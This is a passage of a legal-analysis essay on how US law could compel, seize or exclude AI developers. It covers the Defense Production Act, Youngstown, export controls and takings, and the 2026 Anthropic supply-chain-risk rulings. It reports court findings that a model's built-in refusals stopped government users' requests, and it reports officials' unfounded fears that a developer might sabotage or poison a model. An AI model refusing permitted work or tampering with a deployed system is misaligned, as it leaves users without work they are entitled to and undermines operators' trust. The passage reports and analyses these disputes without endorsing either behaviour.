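In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its government contract. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that officials also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk instead of invoking the act, so no court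 has ruled on whether the act could have removed those limits.

The act came up again in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The *Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using the DPA to pressure Nvidia's board, which then reinstated Huang. The Pentagon denied this to Newsweek. Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, quotes a defence official as saying that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior colleagues had proposed using the act. Trump did say he had been in touch with the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back.

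If officials did discuss it, the legal basis was weak. The act does not let a President change a private company's personnel, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. An unnamed official told the *Post* that the government could instead force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. According to InternetUA's *ЗМІ* (2026), Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that the act lets the government put its own orders first but does not justify using those orders to pressure a company. A judge could find such an order unlawful if the record showed that the military did not need the chips.

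### Could the act force a developer to change its model?

If the Pentagon had used the DPA on Anthropic, it could have issued at least three different orders.

An order to serve the military before other customers would almost certainly be lawful, because that is what section 101 is for.

An order to supply the same model without usage limits is harder to judge. The government would say that it was buying a service Anthropic already sold, and that the President decides which contracts defence requires. Anthropic could cite the Commerce Department's regulations under the act, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A usage policy that binds every customer looks like one of those terms. The government could answer that the phrase covers only prices and delivery, and Commerce could rewrite the regulation.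 Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it would be much weaker if the company had already waived the same limits for another agency.

An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests would be the most legally doubtful. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and a model with different behaviour is arguably a new product. The government's best precedent is probably from March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to make them and did not challenge the order in court, so the precedent is weak evidence that the government could compel an unwilling supplier.

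Section 101 excludes "contracts of employment", so the President could not use it to stop engineers from resigning. If the people who know how to retrain the model left, the company might no longer be capable of performing the order.

The developer might also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making the company produce speech it disagrees with. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are its developer's speech. A judge could avoid that question by reading the Defense Production Act narrowly.

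### Protection for companies that obey

Section 707 of the DPA gives companies a strong reason to comply. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The protection mostly matters in contract disputes. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over late deliveries of passenger jets. The Fifth Circuit let the manufacturer defend itself by showing that it had put military work for the Vietnam War first, even though officials had often made informal requests rather than formal orders. An AI developer that cut off commercial customers to serve the Pentagon could use the same defence.

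Section 707 could also matter for accidents. Suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to supply hacking agents without their usual safeguards, and the agents break into an innocent company. The company could lose a suit against the developer, which would rely on section 707. Unlike the *Boyle* defence for military products, section 707 does not require the developer to have warned the government about known dangers. The company could also lose a suit against the government, which would argue that removing the safeguards was a policy choice protected by the Federal Tort Claims Act.

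Section 707 should not protect carelessness that the order did not require, such as ignoring alerts. A judge might also hesitate to extend it from claims over lost business to claims over serious injuries. Section 707 does not make the government pay if the developer loses a lawsuit. In *Hercules*, the Agent Orange case, the Supreme Court described the section as providing "immunity, not indemnity".

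### The steel seizure

The most important limit on taking over a developer comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, American steelworkers planned to strike on 9 April 1952. President Harry Truman feared that troops would run short of weapons. The night before the planned strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

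Truman named no statute that allowed the seizure. The government argued that his power came from the Constitution as a whole, including his role as commander in chief. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept its decision, but Congress did nothing.

The companies sued Sawyer. A trial judge ordered him to give up the mills, and on 2 June the Supreme Court agreed, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had refused to authorize such seizures to settle labour disputes. The President's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property to keep factories running. Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do.

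Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had ordered a huge weapons programme, that the President had a duty to carry it out, and that earlier presidents had acted first in emergencies and left Congress to respond. The strike that followed the ruling lasted 53 days.

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential actions into three categories:

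1. The President acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. His power is at its greatest, and he normally loses only if the whole federal government lacks the power.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and Congress cannot take it away.

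Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had not used them.

### Applying the categories to model weights

If Congress passed a law that let the President take an AI model's weights, a seizure under that law would fall in the first category of Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown*, where presidential power is greatest. The developer could still argue that the law didn't apply to its model, but it would probably fail to show that the President lacked the power to seize the weights and would have to settle for compensation.

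Without such a law, the dispute would be over the second and third categories. The developer would point out that the DPA once gave the President power to requisition property, and that Congress let that power expire while keeping the powers to order and allocate. That looks like a decision to let presidents direct industry but not take its property. The government would reply that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding it, and that Congress was not considering AI in 1953.

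*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) gives the government's reply some support. The Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of a deal to free hostages. No statute specifically allowed the suspension, but Congress had accepted similar deals for decades. Presidents have no comparable history of seizing software companies, so the developer would have the better case even in the twilight zone, and a rather strong one in peacetime.

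Two old statutes let the government seize private facilities. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If the owner of a "plant, mine, or other facility" refuses to fill the order, the President can seize the facility and run it. The other statute, a military procurement law, allows similar seizures of factories in wartime or when war is imminent.

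A government lawyer would argue that a data centre is a facility and that a model is an article it produces. If a court agreed, officials who took the building would also get the weights stored inside it. The developer would answer that Congress had steel and shells in mind, and that a model with hundreds of millions of civilian users is not exclusively for the armed forces. The developer should win that argument for its ordinary products, but it could lose for a model trained specifically for the Pentagon.

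A President gains a legal advantage by citing a statute, even one that fits badly. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a choice that a statute leaves to his discretion. Truman claimed no statutory power to seize the steel mills, so the steel companies had a simple constitutional case. If a President took a developer's model weights and cited the Defense Production Act, the developer would first have to argue about what the act means.

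### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. After the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest.

This could cut a developer off from foreign investors, customers or suppliers. The government might also claim power over the developer's own assets because it has foreign shareholders. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit allowed the government to freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners were the intended beneficiaries. A shareholder in a business does not normally own the company's property, so the argument is weaker for an AI developer.

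Even a successful order under IEEPA would only freeze the model's weights. The President can use IEEPA to confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreign people, organizations or countries that he finds took part. He could not use it to take an American developer's model and run it.

The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in February 2026, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation when he imposed tariffs on nearly every country. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that Congress grants taxing powers explicitly, and that no President had read the act this way in almost 50 years. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from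 Congress for powers of great economic and political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports.

A developer would cite this decision against any attempt to read a power to nationalize into general words such as "allocate" or "regulate". The comparison isn't exact, because the tariff case concerned taxation, which belongs to Congress, and the DPA's power to compel performance is far more explicit than anything IEEPA contains about tariffs. But a President who used a law about priority orders to take permanent control of a company would be claiming a power that nobody had found in it for more than 70 years.

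### Export controls as leverage

Export controls may give the government more practical power over developers than any of these laws. They can stop a company from selling its model, although they do not let officials take it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before providing its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its other users, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Officials were reportedly worried about the models' ability to find serious software flaws.

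That is a legitimate reason for an export control, but the government can also use export controls to make companies obey it on unrelated matters. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers to restrain AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Greenwalt likewise said that, in Nvidia's case, export controls would work better than the DPA.

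A developer would find an export order harder to challenge than a priority order. It could usually sue under the APA over a binding priority order, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from APA review. To challenge an export order, the developer would have to show that it violated the Constitution or went entirely beyond the statute, and claims of the second kind rarely succeed after *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The developer might argue that officials were punishing it for its views, which the First Amendment forbids. It would need evidence of their motive, which may include an interview in which an official vows to use export controls on uncooperative companies.

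The developer probably could not get compensation either. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government suspended a company's permits to import assault rifles after it had signed contracts for them. The Federal Circuit held that this was not a taking, because the company had no property right to import and sell the guns in a market the government controlled. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that lost its foreign customers overnight, even though an export ban could cost it more than the seizure of one model.

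### What the government would have to pay

The government may take private property for public use, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that judges have no reason to block a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get paid afterwards. An owner whose property is taken by the federal government can normally sue for payment under the Tucker Act.

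The Takings Clause covers more than land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay farmers when it demanded part of their raisin crop. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets are also property. Monsanto had given a federal agency health and safety data about its pesticides. The agency could owe compensation if it took data submitted while the law promised confidentiality and disclosed them or used them to help a competitor. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow such uses, because the company knew the terms when it applied.

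Model weights are valuable largely because the developer keeps them secret, so they fit the *Monsanto* ruling well. But the government could also use that ruling to avoid paying. If a future licensing law let officials use any model submitted for testing, a court might treat a developer that applied for a licence as having accepted those terms. The developer would cite *Horne*, which held that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can charge for. The court would have to decide whether releasing a powerful AI model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides, the products at issue in *Monsanto*.

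### Putting a price on weights

Compensation is normally the property's fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. It is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had taken a tugboat during the Second World War, when its own demand had pushed up prices. The Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay for that increase. Likewise, the military's strong demand for a model would not entitle the developer to extra compensation.

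Nobody regularly buys and sells the weights of leading models, so appraisers would have to estimate their value in one of three ways:

| Method | What an appraiser would measure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The price of training an equivalent model | Ignores failed experiments and the advantage of being ahead |
| Income | The profits the model would have earned | Profits are uncertain and a rival may soon release something better |
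| Market | What investors paid for the company's shares | Includes the staff, the brand and models that do not exist yet |

The two sides' valuations could easily differ by tens of billions of dollars. The government would stress how quickly models go out of date. It would also question the profit forecasts, since Woodward and Rogoyski describe developers with very high debts relative to their income. The developer would answer that buyers were paying enormous sums for this kind of business.

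Compensation would also depend on what the developer kept. If officials copied the weights, kept the copy secret and left the company alone, it could keep selling its service, and its loss might be no more than a fair licence fee. If they also took the computers and barred the company from using the model, it could lose its whole business. The best precedent is *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for most of the Second World War, and the laundry's customers had to go elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for any lasting loss of customers as well as for the use of the building and machines. A developer whose users had moved to a competitor would make the same claim.

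The litigation over the insurer AIG suggests that owners cannot count on compensation. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government took a stake of almost 80 percent in the company in return for an emergency loan. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 the Federal Circuit held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. Investors in an AI developer could likewise be unable to sue if its board agreed to a takeover under pressure.

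### Patents and copyrights

A separate statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets the government use any patented invention or copyrighted work without permission. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction. The statute also protects contractors that use the invention or copyrighted work on the government's behalf and with its authorization or consent, so an AI developer could not stop a rival from using its patented methods on such a federal project.

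The statute would cover only part of what the government needed. It clearly applies to a developer's patents and to code its engineers wrote, but it does not generally cover trade secrets. Copyright in weights is doubtful, because a training process sets the numbers and US copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused copyright for a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. Weights differ somewhat from that picture, because engineers make many choices about how to train them.

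Section 1498 also gives officials no power to enter a data centre and copy files. If they already had the weights, it could protect them from an injunction over the patented methods the model uses, but it would not make an unlawful seizure lawful.

### An injunction or money

The developer wants its model back, and whether a judge can order that depends mainly on whether the seizure was authorized.

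| | Claim for an injunction | Claim for money |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | The President had no power to take the model | The government took property and must pay |
| Best precedent | *Youngstown* | *Monsanto* and *Kimball Laundry* |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Federal Claims |
| If Congress authorized the seizure | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Main difficulty | The government may already have copied the weights | Proving the value, which could take years |

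The government told the Supreme Court in *Youngstown* that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later. The Court disagreed because earlier cases made it doubtful that an owner could recover money for an unauthorized seizure, and because the harm to a working business would be hard to measure. Both reasons would help an AI developer, whose losses would be even harder to measure.

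The rule about unauthorized seizures has since become less harsh. The Federal Circuit held in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) that an owner can claim compensation for an official's act within the general scope of the job, even if the act was unlawful. A developer that could not get its model back might therefore still be paid. But it could not safely pursue compensation and an injunction to return the model at the same time, so it should seek the injunction first.

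Sawyer could also restore everything the steel companies had owned by returning the mills. An AI developer would lack that advantage, because officials could copy a model's weights in hours and keep the copies after returning the originals. A judge could order the government to delete its copies, but in a classified programme neither the developer nor its lawyers could easily check that it had done so.

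The government would ask the judge to let it keep the model for national security reasons. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that a lower court had placed on Navy sonar training to protect whales, because the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm. A judge might likewise accept that the seizure was probably illegal but refuse to order the shutdown of a model that was already defending military networks.

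Speed would therefore matter more than in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the seizure. The developer's best chance would be to sue as soon as it had clear evidence that a seizure was coming and ask for a temporary order against copying the weights.

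## Excluding a supplier on security grounds: the Anthropic cases

A government that cannot lawfully take a developer's models can still refuse to use them and order its contractors to do the same. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026. Two federal courts reviewed its decisions and ruled within a month of each other. They disagreed, although they were considering the same officials and week of events, and largely the same four-page explanation. Their rulings are the best evidence so far of how closely American judges will examine a security claim about AI.

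### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the public ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

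Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

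Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, and to cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He raised the Defense Production Act as an alternative. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

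In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

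The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. On 3 March, Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two statutes

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because each statute led to a different court.

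| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of federal information technology |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
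| Findings the agency must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Required, but the agency can delay it for an urgent national security interest |
| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
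| If the evidence is secret | The government can argue that no court may review the decision | Judges can read classified evidence in private and still rule |

Congress passed the first law in 2010, when it worried about hostile code in imported electronics. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The last row of the table matters most for a classified AI project. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation. If it does, actions taken "under such authority" cannot be reviewed in a bid protest or in federal court. Lawfare, a national security law publication, argues that this phrase may cover only the decision to withhold information and not the designation itself. It adds that the bar on review could not protect an official who exceeded the statute. Both arguments are reasonable, but Lin did not need to settle them because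 the government had filed its entire record publicly.

### Judge Lin on retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed.

To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for what the government did. The government could then avoid liability only by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

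Lin found the first part easy to decide. Michael had written in the risk memorandum that the danger rose when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post. The government had also announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense unless the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

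The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company had stayed silent. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government's lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by signing.

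Lin's answer has a weak point. Hegseth threatened the designation, and a ban reaching every agency, at the meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. He made the threat conditional on the contract term, so a silent refusal would quite possibly have led to much the same measures. Lin's best reply is that the threat came after weeks of press coverage, including Amodei's long January essay on AI abuses and an interview with the *New York Times*.

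The government also asked for the extra leeway that courts give it as an employer or customer. An agency can drop a contractor whose public statements disrupt its work more easily than it can punish someone it has no business relationship with. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because a customer ends its own contract and does not order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

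### Judge Lin on due process

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before taking away something a person has a legal right to. Damage to reputation does not trigger this requirement by itself, so Anthropic had to show that it had also lost a legal right. Lin accepted that it had lost the right to compete for federal work on equal terms.

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but nobody had told it that the Pentagon considered the company a potential saboteur. It learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

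This mattered because the factual basis was wrong. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government produced nothing to contradict this and dropped the argument. Lin thought a short exchange before the designation could have cleared up the mistake.

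She accepted that real urgency can justify acting first, for example when a terrorist group might move its money before officials freeze it. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which made urgency hard to believe here.

### Judge Lin on the statute

Lin quickly ruled against the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban but argued that Defense Secretary Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin held that contractors were entitled to assume he did, particularly because he had written "Effective immediately" and had never withdrawn the order.

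In assessing the designation, Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden acts by an enemy, such as planting malicious code, which are quite different from a company openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon argued that a supplier so difficult in negotiations might turn to sabotage, but it identified no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried or planned to. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. The Pentagon's only remaining claim was that it did not trust Anthropic, and Lin thought that a statute that let officials exclude anyone they distrusted would have no limit.

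The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work. In his letters, he asserted that no such measures were available but did not discuss any. The regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who represented the Pentagon in its contract talks with Anthropic.

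Finally, Lin found the official reasons to be a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. During the lawsuit, the government's stated fear changed from Anthropic interfering with a running model to Anthropic poisoning a later one. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on the company's new cybersecurity model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had started to use it. Officials would be unlikely to do either if they suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

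Anthropic lost its claim that the President had acted ultra vires because neither Congress nor the Constitution allowed him to ban a supplier from the whole government. Lin, citing *Dalton v. Specter*, held that passing references to a few procurement statutes were not enough. The loss mattered little to Anthropic because she had already found that carrying out the same order violated its First Amendment and due process rights. But it shows that the ultra vires claim offers little to a supplier that has no evidence of retaliation.

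### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered Anthropic's case under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed the military's choice of AI suppliers during the war with Iran against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

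On 25 September the same three judges ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The wording of section 4713 gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. On this view the Pentagon had to show a risk that Anthropic would shape the product in a way that stopped it from working as the military needed, but not that Anthropic was hostile.

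Training, including the training of new versions, counted as shaping the product. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution and has blocked it from tasks such as making biological weapons. Katsas quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", and noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. A commander who depends on a model has good reason to care about such restrictions, whatever the developer intended.

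The 2018 Act requires notice before an exclusion unless an urgent security interest justifies delaying it. The majority upheld the immediate exclusion on that ground. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic what it had done and why, then given the company a fair chance to object. The Pentagon considered the objections and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

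This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with one the same court issued five weeks earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before listing it. Lin quoted the circuit's statement that judges "cannot presume" that an earlier response would have made no difference. The 2018 Act's exception for urgent cases may explain the different result. The Pentagon's later review may also have contributed to it, although an agency that has publicly called a decision final is unlikely to reverse it.

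### Why the majority found no retaliation

Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks failed.

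The two courts therefore drew opposite conclusions from much the same material:

| Evidence | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals of government requests | One health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem | Built-in restrictions can stop official work |
| An Anthropic executive's question about a military operation | A single remark, after which Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection | A dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform |
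| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Direct evidence that he was punishing speech | Heated language about a refused contract term |
| The order of events | Punishment came the day after a public refusal | Punishment came when negotiations failed |

Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. That rule is sensible for stray remarks, since officials often speak foolishly about lawful decisions, but it works less well here because the post was itself an official order. The phrase about the press also came from the risk memorandum, which was meant to give a measured explanation.

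The majority's timeline is fairly convincing evidence against one version of Anthropic's claim, that the Pentagon excluded the company for its general views on AI safety. But Lin was concerned more narrowly with Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during this dispute, and the Pentagon's tolerance before the dispute is little evidence of how it reacted to that criticism.

The majority's reasoning on the statute is also hard to reconcile with its reasoning on the First Amendment. The majority located the statutory danger in how Anthropic trains Claude, but found under the First Amendment that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. Accepting that term would not have removed any trained behaviour from the model. A defender of the ruling could answer that the refusal was evidence of how Anthropic would train its next model. That is possible, though Anthropic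 had been quite open about both its refusal and its training.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim, Reason reports. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her position, describing her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk.

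Her concern was already clear at the court's hearing in May. "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," she told the lawyers, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She pointed out that Michael's memorandum nevertheless accused the company of bad motives. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she thought the Pentagon had failed to support its claims.

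The text of section 4713 gives her conclusion considerable support. The definition lists sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. The earlier items are all things a spy or saboteur would do, so "manipulate" plausibly means tampering. The manipulation must also be carried out "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works. Those words suggest that someone is using the product against its owner, and they poorly describe a developer that announces what its product will refuse to do and lets the buyer test it first.

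In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that Congress's purpose supports the same conclusion. Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the legislative history describes a different kind of threat.

Another problem with the broad reading is that almost any AI supplier could qualify as a supply chain risk. The reading treats training as manipulation regardless of motive, yet every developer trains its models, and every leading developer trains them to refuse some requests. The only real limits left would be the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and judges are likely to defer to officials on both.

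The majority has the better argument about "any person", because Congress plainly dropped the requirement that the person be an adversary, but Henderson seems to be right about "manipulate". An ordinary American company can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act, but the government should have to suspect it of tampering with something.

### Wording, record or deference?

The difference between the two statutes explains much of the split. Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary", which section 4713 does not contain, and on a regulation that applies only to section 3252. Neither court could rule on the other's statute, because the 2018 Act allows only the D.C. Circuit to review an exclusion under section 4713, and the section 3252 designation was not before that court. Both rulings on the statutes could therefore be correct.

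The wording of the two laws cannot explain everything, because both require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to end the contract in the normal way, and Amodei had offered to help with that. The government told Lin that ending the contract would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work, but she noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem.

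The same First Amendment governs both cases, but the courts reviewed different actions. Lin's case included the President's post and the contractor ban, which both went so far beyond any plausible security need that they made the whole episode look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, which is much easier to defend as a customer's ordinary choice.

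Deference probably accounts for the rest. Lin accepted that she owed officials deference on national security, but she used the record to test whether they believed their own explanation. An email containing the words "very close", sent two days after a memorandum calling the same company an unacceptable threat, is difficult to explain under that test. The majority asked whether the record could support the officials' conclusion. An unpredictable model and a supplier with strong opinions about war are enough to meet that standard.

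The D.C. Circuit's approach is more dangerous if the official is vindictive, and Lin's is riskier if the official is right. A judge who wrongly keeps a supplier in a weapons system could get soldiers killed, while wrongly keeping one out mostly costs the supplier money. That is a fair reason for judges to defer on military systems, but it doesn't justify telling the housing finance agency to stop using a chatbot.

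### Critics, defenders and the next appeal

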